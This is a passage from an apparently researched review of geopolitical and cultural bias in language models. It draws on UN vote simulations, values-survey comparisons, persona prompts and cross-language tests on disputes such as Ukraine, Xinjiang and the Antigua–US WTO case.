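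The same models that gave autocrats low approval ratings in a survey still named some as role models when asked a more open question. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked them who is a Libyan role model, a Cuban role model and so on for 222 nationalities. In English, 38% of the names were political figures, and the researchers classified 36% of those as authoritarian, including Fidel Castro and Bashar al-Assad. They think the models may take "role model" to mean somebody historically important.

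Forced choice can't explain every result, however. In the test of rival historical accounts, GPT-4o mini had two ways to avoid taking a side and used neither on the unlabelled events between the United States and China. When Choi and colleagues asked which country was more irresponsible, the same model declined to answer more often than most other models. It seems to avoid judging a country's character but to answer questions about history as if they had a correct answer.

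### Can an instruction remove the lean?

Salnikov and colleagues added a line asking the model for an answer that was unbiased and free of stereotypes, but this had very little effect. GPT-4o mini's preference for the American account over the Chinese one went from 81% to 83%, and GigaChat's from 71% to 67%. Llama moved a little towards neutrality, with "both equally correct" rising from 43% to 52%.

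When told to answer as a Chinese patriot, all four models chose the Chinese account at least 93% of the time. The persona even changed answers about events that did not involve China. On events between Britain and the United States, GPT-4o mini went from never calling both accounts misleading to doing so 55% of the time.

The contrast makes sense because only the patriot instruction specifies what to do. If a model's answers already treat the American account as correct, a request to be unbiased gives it no reason to change them. The patriot results are evidence that the models can follow a role, but they provide little evidence about the models' defaults.

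Giving a model a more specific role can make its answers depend less on the language of the question. In BorderLines, GPT-4 named the country that controls a territory 76.9% of the time when asked in that country's language and 63.2% of the time in the other claimants' languages, a relative gap of about 22%. Having GPT-4 begin its answer with "As a UN peacekeeper" cut the gap to 10%, while having it begin as a citizen of the claimant country raised it to 34%. On Crimea, GPT-4 had answered "Russia" in Russian and "Ukraine" in Ukrainian, but as a peacekeeper it answered "Ukraine" in both.

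Choi and colleagues used a more elaborate method to simulate votes. Before the model votes on a new draft, their program finds two drafts from earlier years on a similar subject, one adopted and one rejected, and the model votes on each in its assigned role. The model then receives the country's real vote, along with its delegate's speech if there is one, and writes down what it got wrong. The researchers scored the simulated votes for accuracy against the real ones, with 100 as a perfect score.

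GPT-4o mini improved from 41 to 59 for Russia, from 28 to 44 for China and from 43 to 60 for Britain. Llama gained at most 6 points for any country and fell from 72 to 54 for Russia, where it had scored highest. Mistral and Qwen each got worse for four of the five countries, possibly because the prompts became too long for them. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before it answers, scored between 59 and 73 without this help. All these remedies correct a model's picture of what governments do, but they don't determine how it should answer when nobody has assigned it a government.

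### Questions close to the developer's home

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, come close to the view that models simply take their developers' side, which would leave little of the Western lean to explain. They had models describe political figures in the UN's six official languages and analysed the moral judgments in the descriptions. Western and non-Western models judged prominent actors in geopolitical conflicts differently, and the same model gave different judgments in Chinese and in English.

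Two groups of models can differ without each favouring its own side, since both could lean towards the West, one less than the other. GigaChat, a Russian model, preferred American accounts to Soviet ones, which fits a shared Western lean better than a lean towards Russia. Qwen, a Chinese model, was strongly negative about China in two of Choi and colleagues' three tests.

The developer's country matters a great deal on a narrower set of subjects. Alali and colleagues asked five questions about China, on its treatment of minorities, Xinjiang, Tibet, the South China Sea and its artificial islands. DeepSeek's answers supported the Chinese government's position on all five, Mistral's on two, Gemini's on one and the other six models' on none. DeepSeek's answers on minorities and Xinjiang sometimes changed with the wording or the method, but its answers on Tibet, the South China Sea and the artificial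 islands did not. On the remaining 19 issues, DeepSeek differed from the majority only once, when it supported Russia over Japan on the Kuril Islands, and that answer also varied with the wording.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has tested the same thing. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The test consisted of 190 open questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The shares behind that ratio can be quite small. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports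 that DeepSeek V3.1 echoed such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models.

In December 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* applied an expanded version of the test to a model from Moonshot, another Chinese company. Kimi's answers matched about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These scores aren't comparable with the September ones. The agency's later reports on Chinese models don't include the test. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026) covers capability and cost, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers hacking.

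Not every study finds this gap between languages. *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics, and found almost the same refusals and official lines in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. Its results may differ because a public chatbot can have filters that the underlying model lacks. The choice of topics could also matter.

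CAISI's test also looks only for the Chinese government's narratives, as chosen by the US government, and more questions about China wouldn't change that. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, presented the September results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". A model that repeated every American talking point could still get a perfect score, although this doesn't make the count wrong. Independent researchers' tests can favor a side too. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models with ten prompts about Taiwan, starts from the premise that Taiwan is a sovereign state, which Beijing disputes.

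DeepSeek repeats Beijing's line on Xinjiang, yet in Chupilkin's study its votes matched France's more closely than those of any other permanent member of the Security Council. This is partly because the General Assembly seldom holds recorded votes on China's own territory or its treatment of minorities. Suppose 50 of the study's 5,555 resolutions concerned those subjects. If DeepSeek went from opposing China on all 50 to agreeing on all 50, its S-score with China, which runs from 0 to 1 in that study, would rise by 50 ÷ 5,555, or less than 0.01. The voting test was also in English, and DeepSeek repeats China's official positions less often in that language. Its closeness to France may mostly reflect how often it votes no.

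DeepSeek looks much like its American competitors on questions that aren't about China. In the survey about world leaders, DeepSeek V3's English answers rated leaders of democracies 0.18 higher than leaders of autocracies, a slightly larger gap than GPT-4o's 0.15. Its pro-Beijing answers therefore seem to be an exception for certain subjects. That exception may have been added late in training, since *It's the humans, not the data* (Bladon, 2026) traces geopolitical bias to post-training.

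### Principles and actors

Endorsing a principle is different from trusting the country that invokes it, so a model can support Palestinian self-determination in a vote and prefer the American account of the Greek Civil War without contradicting itself. But the answers that Alali and colleagues collected suggest that principles may explain much of what looks like trust. All nine models called promoting democracy a good foreign policy, and eight approved of intervention to protect human rights. Most of them also sided with the Ukrainians, the Palestinians and the minorities of Xinjiang, each of whom can appeal to a widely accepted rule against conquest, occupation or persecution.

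A model that applied such rules consistently would agree with Washington about Ukraine and Xinjiang and disagree with it about the Palestinians, so its apparent lean would depend on which disputes the researchers chose. Many of the Assembly's contested resolutions concern Israel, an issue on which the United States is nearly alone, so a test based on them could make the model look anti-American. The same model could look pro-American when tested on the historical accounts, which come largely from the Cold War and disputes with China and contain many occasions on which the Western side could claim to be defending democracy.

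Swapping the country labels gives limited support to the idea that models also judge the actor. GPT-4o mini's answers to the same pairs of texts changed greatly when the prompt attributed them to the wrong countries, so the supposed speaker mattered. But the largest change was towards calling both accounts misleading, which is a fair description of mislabelled accounts rather than a sign of distrust. The swap has little bearing on questions close to the developer's home. It counts somewhat against forced choice as the main cause of the American lean, since the models readily chose the neutral options once they had a reason to.

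Principles don't explain every result either. GPT-4o mini strongly preferred American accounts to British ones on events such as the Pig War of 1859. That was a border dispute over islands near Vancouver, and neither side was defending democracy. The test covered only 11 such events, so the preference might reflect how the researchers worded the accounts. If it appeared again in a larger and more careful set of events, it would be the clearest sign so far of a lean towards the United States itself.

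## Which countries' views do models represent badly?

The tests described so far mostly compare models with the Security Council's five permanent members. The UN has 188 other members, and some of their grievances have no counterpart among the five. One is the complaint, mentioned earlier, by Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state of fewer than 100,000 people, that the United States had not complied with a World Trade Organization (WTO) ruling. In the 2014 General Debate, Prime Minister Gaston Browne (2014, *National Statement*) said that ten years had passed since the ruling. He reminded the Assembly that President Obama had said the day before that bigger nations shouldn't be able to bully smaller ones.

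Antigua brought the case in 2003 over American efforts to prosecute foreign online gambling companies. The WTO eventually gave Antigua the right to suspend $21 million a year in intellectual property rights held by American firms, according to Radio Jamaica News' *WTO dispute with US may take another generation to settle*. In USTR's *Statement on Internet Gambling* (2007), the American government replied that the award was "not paramount" because it was already clarifying its WTO commitments on gambling. The dispute was still open in January 2025, according to Jamaica Observer's *Antigua believes another generation will be needed to settle WTO dispute* (2025).

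A comparison with the permanent five can't detect Antigua's position, because the votes it uses don't cover whether the United States should settle. Two models that gave opposite answers to that question could be the same distance from each of the five. Adding Antigua's own voting record wouldn't help, for the same reason. A voting test could detect another part of the speech, Browne's condemnation of the American blockade of Cuba, because the Assembly does vote on that.

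A model can neglect a country's position in three measurable ways. *Distance* means that the model's default answers differ from the country's, which a researcher can measure by putting the same questions to both. *Ignorance* means that the model can't give the country's position when asked. A researcher could test this by asking what Antigua wants from the United States and checking the answer against the speech. *Omission* means that the position is missing from an open answer where it belongs. A researcher could ask about the online gambling case many times and count the answers that include Antigua's complaint.

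Of the ways a model can represent a country's views badly, only ignorance of those views is clearly a fault. A model can't be close to both sides of a dispute, and a short answer has to leave something out.

A model can also match a country's positions closely while lacking information about that country's views or leaving them out. GPT-5's closest matches in Chupilkin's voting test were small states that, like the model, nearly always vote yes. Timor-Leste was the closest, but that doesn't show that GPT-5 could name any of its government's goals.

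### How far are models from each country's public?

Most of the evidence on how far models are from each country's views comes from opinion surveys, which measure the views of the public, not of governments. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) gave one of Anthropic's models 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's international polls and 353 from the World Values Survey, a long-running study of social, political and moral values. For each question, they compared the probability the model gave each option with the share of people in each country who chose it. They scored similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. On average, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States,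 Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

A model's answers can be closer to Americans' than to any other country's and still differ a lot from them. On whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose it. If these were the only two options, the model's similarity would be about 0.55 with Americans and 0.22 with Russians, using the version of the distance that runs from 0 to 1.

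*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) used only ten questions but covered 107 countries and territories. Answers to the questions, on topics such as trust, religion, abortion and national pride, place each country on a map with two axes. One axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance and environmental protection. The other runs from traditional to secular values. The researchers put the questions to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and measured the straight-line distance on the map from each model to each country.

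GPT-4o was farthest from Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) and Ghana (3.95). Jordan was also the farthest country from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4o was closest to Finland (0.20) and Andorra (0.21), and its average distance across countries was 2.42.

Later studies confirm the direction of these results but cast doubt on the exact positions. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the map test on twelve models, nine of them small. The ten models they could place, including four Chinese ones, all landed in the self-expression half. But GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, from the same company, were about 3 units apart, which is more than GPT-4o's average distance from a country in the earlier study. Changing only the tone of the prompt moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units. Nguyen and Ahmad couldn't place the other two models because they refused to answer some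 of the questions. One of these was AceGPT, the only model in the study designed for Arabic speakers.

With errors this large, a distance of 0.20 from Finland is weak evidence about Finland in particular. Jordan's position at the far end is more certain because its distance from GPT-4o is larger than any shift that tone produced, and because both friendly and combative tones tended to push models further towards secular, self-expressive answers.

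*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared eight models, including GPT-5, with 66 countries and regions on 144 World Values Survey questions. Each model gave a percentage for every answer option. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 with the United States, 0.895 with Chile, 0.788 with Myanmar and 0.786 with Egypt. When asked in English, all eight models, including the three Chinese ones, were closer to the German public than to the Chinese public.

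In some countries, public opinion is close to the world average, so almost any moderate set of answers will match it well. Liu and colleagues therefore used the average of all countries' answers as a benchmark and measured how well it matched each country. DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as the benchmark did, and it matched some other rich countries better. It matched most countries less well than the benchmark did, including Chile, which had the second-highest raw score.

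These figures may not quite reflect the models' own answers, because a model that has to give percentages may estimate how people in general would answer. Egypt and Myanmar restrict political speech, so some people there may have given the pollsters safe answers, which would account for part of the distance.

Models' advice seems to show a similar pattern. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, for users from ten countries. Two other models rated the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and the study subtracted a score for each country's public based on the World Values Survey. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the country's public. The gap was 1.85 for Nigeria and 0.82 for India, but −0.43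 for Japan, the only country where the advice was more collectivist than the public.

Jeripity Venkata attributes the Japanese result to outdated stereotypes in the training text, but a model that gave everyone the same advice might also produce it. Nigeria's public was the most collectivist of the ten and Japan's the most individualist, so identical advice would err in opposite directions for the two countries.

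### Why do votes and surveys give nearly opposite rankings?

In Chupilkin's study, the United States was farther from every model than the other permanent members of the UN Security Council were, yet in the surveys the American public is among the closest. The reverse is true of West Africa, whose delegations were among those that models agreed with most in Zhang and colleagues' voting study, while Ghana's public was one of the three farthest from GPT-4o on the values map.

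Some of this reflects real differences between governments and their publics, as with the United States on the right to food. A model's answer can't match both, so whether it represents the country badly on that subject depends on whether a researcher compares it with the government's position or the public's.

The other reason is that votes and surveys cover different subjects. Governments have no official position on most World Values Survey questions, such as whether people can generally be trusted, and a vote on disarmament doesn't show what Ghanaians think of abortion. To isolate the difference between governments and publics, researchers would need polls from many countries on the same subjects as the recorded votes. None of these survey studies pairs its questions with votes.

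Surveys also leave out many countries. Liu and colleagues' study covers 66 countries and regions, about a third of the UN's membership, and omits Antigua and Barbuda. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that averaging a country's answers hides the disagreement within it.

### Do models know what a country's position is?

A model's default answers can be far from the views of a country's public even when the model can describe those views accurately. Tao and colleagues tested for this by also telling the models to answer as an average person born and living in each country. The table shows how far GPT-4o's answers were from the real survey results with and without this instruction.

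| Public | Default answers | Answers as a person from there |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Average of all 107 | 2.42 | 1.57 |

GPT-4o's default answers were farther from Jordanian views than from those of any other country, but nearly exact when it was asked to answer as a Jordanian. Its default answers matched Finnish views closely, but asking it to answer as a Finn made the match worse. GPT-4o may exaggerate national differences, which would help with a country whose views are far from most others' but overshoot for one that its default answers already match.

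Durmus and colleagues found direct evidence of such exaggeration in the earlier Anthropic model. When they asked it how a Russian would answer a question about sex between unmarried adults, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9%. About 31% of Russians actually chose that answer, roughly the same share as among Americans.

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 101 World Values Survey questions in 13 countries. When asked how a person from a given country would answer, three of the four models improved most for Jordan. The models also improved a lot for Egypt, India, China and Kenya, partly because their default answers had been far from public opinion there. The forecasts got better on religion, gender roles and work, but remained weak on democracy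 and trust in institutions, which are closer to foreign policy.

The average gap between GPT-5.4's answers and the publics' answers fell only from 0.34 to 0.27, where 0 is a perfect match. The gap overstates the model's lack of information about public opinion, because the model gave a single answer to each question. If 62% of a country says yes and 38% says no, even the best single answer leaves a gap of 0.38.

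Wealth and internet access seem to affect how well models represent a country's views more consistently than region does. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) had four models predict how willing people in 125 countries think others are to pay towards climate action. Claude did best, with an average error of about 5 percentage points, but the models were less accurate for poorer countries and those with less internet access. *Implicit bias in digital health* found that models also represent health attitudes better in countries where more people use the internet.

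All of these studies concern public opinion. No published study appears to break down accuracy by country for governments' stated foreign policy, except for the five permanent members of the Security Council, whose votes Choi and colleagues had models simulate. *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* comes closest to a broader test, having models predict how Council members voted. However, 17,020 of the 17,430 votes in its data were yes, so a program that always predicted yes would be right about 98% of the time without using any information about any country.

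A better measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for yes, no and abstain. That program would score 0.33 on it. GPT-4o probably scored 0.68. The main text gives 0.82 for voting and 0.68 for a separate test with two possible outcomes, while the appendix reverses them. The appendix is more likely to be right, because two weak models scored exactly 0.33 in the same set of results as the 0.68, and 0.33 is the score for always giving the same answer when there are three options.

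*Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* groups these results by who drafted the resolution, not by who voted on it. GPT-4o scored 0.54 on drafts from the UN's group of Western states and 0.69 on drafts from other states. The data include votes only from countries that have served on the Council, so Antigua and Barbuda, which never has, is missing.

Tests of ordinary facts give some indication of where models' knowledge of governments' positions would be weakest. In *ListQA* (2026), which asks for lists of facts, models did worst on Africa and Asia. *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (2026) asked a model for national statistics and found that it more often refused or had no data for poorer countries. When asked about Afghanistan's computing hardware, the model replied that Afghanistan is "a country, not a computing entity". The pattern had exceptions, since Laos and Madagascar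 were among the 20 countries it answered for most often.

This kind of missing information may be fairly easy to supply. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) found that models were less accurate at checking statements from the Global South, but more than 98% accurate when they had the right document. For foreign policy, the General Debate speeches could be those documents.

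The speeches could also supply the answers for a proper test, designed like *NaijaFacts* (2026). *NaijaFacts* has 118 to 125 questions for each of the 54 African countries, in the same mix of subjects, with answers from each country's own records. A foreign-policy version might take ten positions from each government's speech. For Antigua in 2014, these would include ending the Security Council veto and changing the income rule that denies small Caribbean states cheap loans. The test should also include some positions that a model couldn't guess from the country's region or income.

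### Whose positions go unmentioned?

Nobody appears to have published a count of which governments' positions chatbots include in open-ended answers about international disputes. The closest evidence concerns how often models mention countries at all. In *Geographic and Geopolitical Biases of Language Models*, Faisal and Anastasopoulos (2022) had small early models continue phrases such as "However, in Spain", naming each of 67 countries equally often. They then linked the people, places and organisations in the output to countries.

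About 11.5% of these references were to the United States, compared with 1.5% if all 67 countries had equal shares. The ten most-mentioned countries took a larger share than they do in real news. For both GPT-2 and BLOOM, a multilingual model, those ten included all five permanent members of the UN Security Council and no African or Latin American country. These figures are only a rough guide to whose views models leave out, because today's chatbots are far larger and naming a country isn't the same as reporting its position.

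*Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026) examined which sources search engines' AI summaries cite for health questions. In smaller markets, the summaries often cited American and international institutions ahead of local ones, and the language of the question affected how many local sources appeared. If the same happens with international disputes, an answer about the gambling case might cite the US Trade Representative's account and not Antigua's.

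*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that chatbots gave fewer citations and less accurate answers in Hindi, and suggested that their searches weren't finding enough relevant material. A chatbot that relies on search can easily omit a government's position if the search doesn't find it.

Counting omissions requires a rule for which positions an answer should include, since a three-paragraph answer can't cover 193 governments. The simplest rule is to require the position of each party to the dispute. An answer about the WTO gambling case would then have to include Antigua's complaint, but a general answer about American trade policy would not. Where several small states share a position, one sentence about the group could be enough. Browne, for example, complained about loans on behalf of Caribbean states generally.

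The researcher should then ask the same model directly about each position it left out. If the model describes Antigua's complaint correctly, it omitted the complaint because of how it selects material for an answer, and giving it more documents about Antigua may not help.

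## How far do the language of the question, an assigned role or an instruction move the answer?

Most of the tests described so far were in English and didn't ask the model to speak for a country. But people question chatbots in many languages, and a company or ministry that builds a service on a model can add standing instructions, including a role. An assigned role can reverse a model's answer. The language of the question more often changes how strongly a model leans than which side it leans towards. Requests to be neutral have had small or unpredictable effects.

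### One war in 112 languages

In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate their agreement with ten pairs of statements about the war in Ukraine. In the pair on Crimea, for example, one statement says Russia has a legitimate claim because of its historical ties, and the other says Ukraine has one because of its recognised borders. Each model rated each statement ten times in each of 112 languages, for a total of 67,200 answers.

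Chupilkin gives each language a score called the balance, which is the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones. A model that gave the pro-Russian statements 20 out of 100 and the pro-Ukrainian ones 80 would score −60. The subtraction cancels out a general tendency to agree, so that tendency can't produce a result here as it can in the voting tests.

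| Language of the question | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.5 |
| Swedish | −53.9 |
| Russian | −45.0 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.7 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.3 |

These averages of the three models lean towards Ukraine in all 112 languages. The choice of statements probably contributes to this. One pair contrasts Russia's use of force to keep Ukraine out of NATO with Ukraine's wish to join, and a model applying a general rule against invasion would side with Ukraine. But *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) found a similar lean with politicians' social media posts. Most models supported posts from Ukrainian political groups and opposed those from Russia's ruling party.

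Most of the gap between the Russian and Ukrainian scores comes from unusually pro-Ukrainian answers in Ukrainian rather than pro-Russian answers in Russian. Chupilkin gave each of 197 countries the average score of its official languages, and the mean across countries was −47.9. The Russian-language score is only 3 points from that mean, while the Ukrainian-language score is almost 23 points away.

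The country scores resemble real political divisions. They have a correlation of 0.57 with the share of the public that views Russia favourably in the 35 countries that the Pew Research Center surveyed. Across 183 countries, the correlation is 0.38 with a failure to support Ukraine in six votes that Chupilkin's earlier voting test left out, all from the Assembly's emergency special session. Among 41 donor countries, the correlation with aid to Ukraine as a share of the economy is −0.71, so the languages of bigger donors tend to get more pro-Ukrainian answers. The scores share 32% of their variation with public opinion, 15% with the votes and 50% with aid (the squares of the correlations).

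Chupilkin's 95% interval for the correlation with public opinion, 0.44 to 0.62, allows for variation in the statements and answers but treats the 35 countries as fixed. If the countries are instead treated as a sample of all countries, the usual formula gives an interval of about 0.29 to 0.76. Countries that share a language also share a score, so the 183 voting countries provide far fewer than 183 independent observations. When Chupilkin merged countries with identical languages to check whether this affected the results, all three correlations became slightly stronger.

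### Could weak language skills explain the pattern?

A model that is weak in a language might rate statements it can't fully interpret near the middle of the scale, whichever side they favour. That would move the balance towards zero, which counts as more Russia-leaning in this study. If the models could interpret only half the Sango statements, answered those exactly as they do in Swedish, and gave the rest the same middling rating, the Sango balance would be about −27, almost exactly the score Chupilkin reports.

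The countries at the Russia-leaning end are the Central African Republic, Mali, the Maldives, Algeria and Laos, and they fit this explanation well. The 112 languages include Sango, Bambara, Dhivehi, Tamazight and Lao, none of which has much text online. Chupilkin notes that several of these countries have military ties with Russia and calls the overlap suggestive. But the Central African Republic scores −38.3, and if that is the average of its two official languages, French must score about −49, which is slightly more favourable to Ukraine than the world average. Sango alone would then put the country at the Russia-leaning end, and the models' training data is unlikely to contain much Russian propaganda in Sango.

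The methods section reports no test of how well the models understand the rarer languages. Software produced and checked the translations, and Chupilkin says these checks don't establish that the statements mean the same thing in every language. Another of the study's checks leaves out countries that use English, French or Spanish, but this doesn't address the problem either, because the rarer languages remain.

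Two other studies bear on the idea that weak ability can look like moderation. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave models of several sizes a political questionnaire in various roles. The smallest models scored near the centre in every role, which the paper cautiously interprets as a weak signal rather than centrism. In *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026), English averaged −1.10 on a left-right scale and most other languages also averaged below zero, but the rarer languages Amharic and Northern Sotho averaged +1.18 and +1.22. So a poor grasp of a language may also distort answers in ways that don't look like moderation.

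Weak language skills can't explain all of Chupilkin's results. Models have far more Mandarin text than Swedish to learn from, yet Mandarin is 11 points closer to zero. The correlation is strongest for the donor countries, which are mostly rich and have languages the models handle well. The correlation with UN votes is the most doubtful of the three because it covers the most countries whose languages have little written text. Many of these countries are in Africa, where abstentions on Ukraine were common.

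A fairly easy control could settle whether a model favours Russia in a given language or is only guessing. Researchers could add pairs of statements, one indisputably true and one indisputably false, in all 112 languages. If the models rated the true statements 95 points higher than the false ones in Swedish but only 50 points higher in Sango, the Sango score on the war would need a large correction. The existing answers could also help, since a model that is guessing should rate both statements in a pair near the middle of the scale, while one that favours Russia should rate the pro-Russian statement higher.

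### Death tolls, documents and islands

Factual estimates change with language, as ratings of opinions do. Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, how many people died in each of 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurdish targets. They asked about each airstrike 50 times in each side's language. The estimates were 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish, with margins of error of about 11 and 12 percentage points.

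The model also denied the attack, or described a different one, more often in the attacker's language. The researchers counted 50 such answers in Hebrew and 7 in Arabic, and 52 in Turkish and none in Kurdish. When asked in Turkish about Turkish airstrikes, GPT-3.5 often described the killing of 13 Turkish captives in a cave by the Kurdish militant group PKK. If all these answers count as zero deaths, the gap between the languages grows to more than 50%.

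The estimates were lower in the attacker's language both times, although Turkish has several times as many speakers as Kurdish and Hebrew has far fewer than Arabic. The amount of text in each language therefore can't explain the direction of this gap. Steinert and Kazenwadel think that the model confuses little-known strikes with famous ones, and that different strikes are famous in different languages.

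When the researchers looked up the Israeli strikes in Arabic news reports, the death tolls matched those in an international conflict database. GPT-3.5's estimates were well above these tolls in both languages, so its lower Hebrew figures were, on average, more accurate than its higher Arabic ones. A smaller repeat with GPT-4 on ten strikes from each conflict found the same gap between languages, but both models are now old.

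A newer model's answers showed a similar contrast in tone, but their facts were consistent. Smirnov (2026), in *The Language You Ask In*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the English version of a 2019 statement in which Ukrainian civil society groups set out "red lines" for the new president, Volodymyr Zelensky. One conversation was in Russian and the other in Ukrainian. Both answers correctly identified the signatories and the date. The Russian answer described the signatories as a "quasi-elite" ideologically supervising an elected leader, which resembles how Russian state media describe such groups. The Ukrainian answer described them as a professionalised, pro-Western civic elite and compared them to watchdogs.

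This is more an illustration than a measurement, as Smirnov largely acknowledges, because there was only one conversation in each language and a repeat might have come out differently. The model also had to translate the statement before analysing it, so its verdict was based partly on its own Russian or Ukrainian version, and any slant in the translation could have carried over. This is worth testing, since Bladon found that for one model the language of the scenario mattered much more than the language of the question.

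Asking a question in a country's language does not always move the answer towards that country's position. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) tested models from different countries on four East Asian disputes, two of them over islands, in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English. A Korean model supported Korea in all four languages. When asked in Japanese, models rarely agreed with Japan, and many of their answers were neutral or sided with Korea. In the study of 24 political issues by Alali and colleagues, changing the language was among the most effective of five ways to shift an answer, but many answers stayed the same under all five.

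### What a role changes

Role prompts have much larger effects, as with the Chinese patriot persona in the test of rival historical accounts. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a 2026 study in which the persona, not the choice of model, determined the answer to political questions. The best evidence on international disputes comes from UN Security Council votes, because a model's answers in the role of a country can be checked against how that country voted.

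*UNSC-Bench* (Nangia, Gokrani and Lazzaroni, 2026) tested 26 models on 469 Security Council drafts from 1947 to 2025. It first asked each model to vote based on its "own judgment", then as the representative of each permanent member. Permanent members had vetoed 211 of the drafts, so this test includes many failed proposals, which the General Assembly test lacked.

When given no role, the seven versions of leading models in the main comparison voted yes on 70 to 99% of the drafts. The permanent members' rates ranged from 59% for Russia to 80% for France. GPT-5 voted yes 95% of the time, so it must have supported nearly nine in ten of the vetoed drafts. The Assembly test's use of only resolutions that had passed therefore does not fully explain why GPT-5 tended to vote yes there.

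DeepSeek's result is more surprising, because the version in this test voted yes on 99% of drafts, whereas the DeepSeek model in Chupilkin's voting test supported only 38% of Assembly resolutions. The two tests used different model versions, texts and prompts, and Nangia and colleagues asked for reasons along with the vote instead of a single word. Whichever of these differences matters most, DeepSeek's frequent no votes in Chupilkin's test, and its apparent closeness to France, don't look like a stable default.

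Nangia and colleagues score the votes with macro F1. For each of yes, no and abstain, this measure combines the share of the model's predictions of that vote that were right with the share of real votes of that kind that the model predicted, then averages the three results. A perfect score is 1. A program that always voted yes would be right about 66.5% of American votes and would find every American yes, so it would score 2 × 0.665 ÷ 1.665 = 0.80 for yes. It would score 0 for no and abstain, for an average of 0.27. The table compares the models' scores with that program's, first without a role and then in the role of the country at the top of the column.

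| Voter | United States | Russia | China | United Kingdom | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 | 0.28 → 0.77 | 0.25 → 0.79 | 0.27 → 0.68 | 0.33 → 0.75 | 0.36 → 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 0.35 → 0.69 | 0.32 → 0.71 | 0.34 → 0.57 | 0.36 → 0.66 | 0.33 → 0.55 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (thinking) | 0.29 → 0.67 | 0.25 → 0.66 | 0.28 → 0.53 | 0.28 → 0.60 | 0.29 → 0.51 |
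| Kimi K2 (thinking) | 0.32 → 0.66 | 0.36 → 0.65 | 0.33 → 0.51 | 0.35 → 0.61 | 0.33 → 0.54 |

"Thinking" marks versions that reason step by step before they answer. Without a role, DeepSeek votes almost like the always-yes program, and none of the four is much closer to one country than to the others. GPT-5 comes nearest to France, which votes yes most often. Voting yes at a more realistic rate doesn't align a model with one country either. The non-thinking version of Kimi K2 voted yes 70% of the time, close to the American rate, but scored only 0.35 to 0.37 with each of the five countries.

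When models are assigned a country's role, their scores roughly double or better for most countries. They score lowest as France, probably because France voted no on only 17 of the 469 drafts, compared with 106 for Russia, and missing a few no votes lowers the score a lot on this measure. The low French scores are therefore weak evidence that models know less about French policy.

Models with greater general ability scored higher when assigned a country's role. Scores correlated with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, at between 0.55 and 0.80 depending on the country, with most of the gain among the strongest models. Mistral Large, a French model, scored 0.32 in the role of France. GigaChat, a Russian model, scored 0.30 in the role of Russia, little better than it would have scored by always voting yes.

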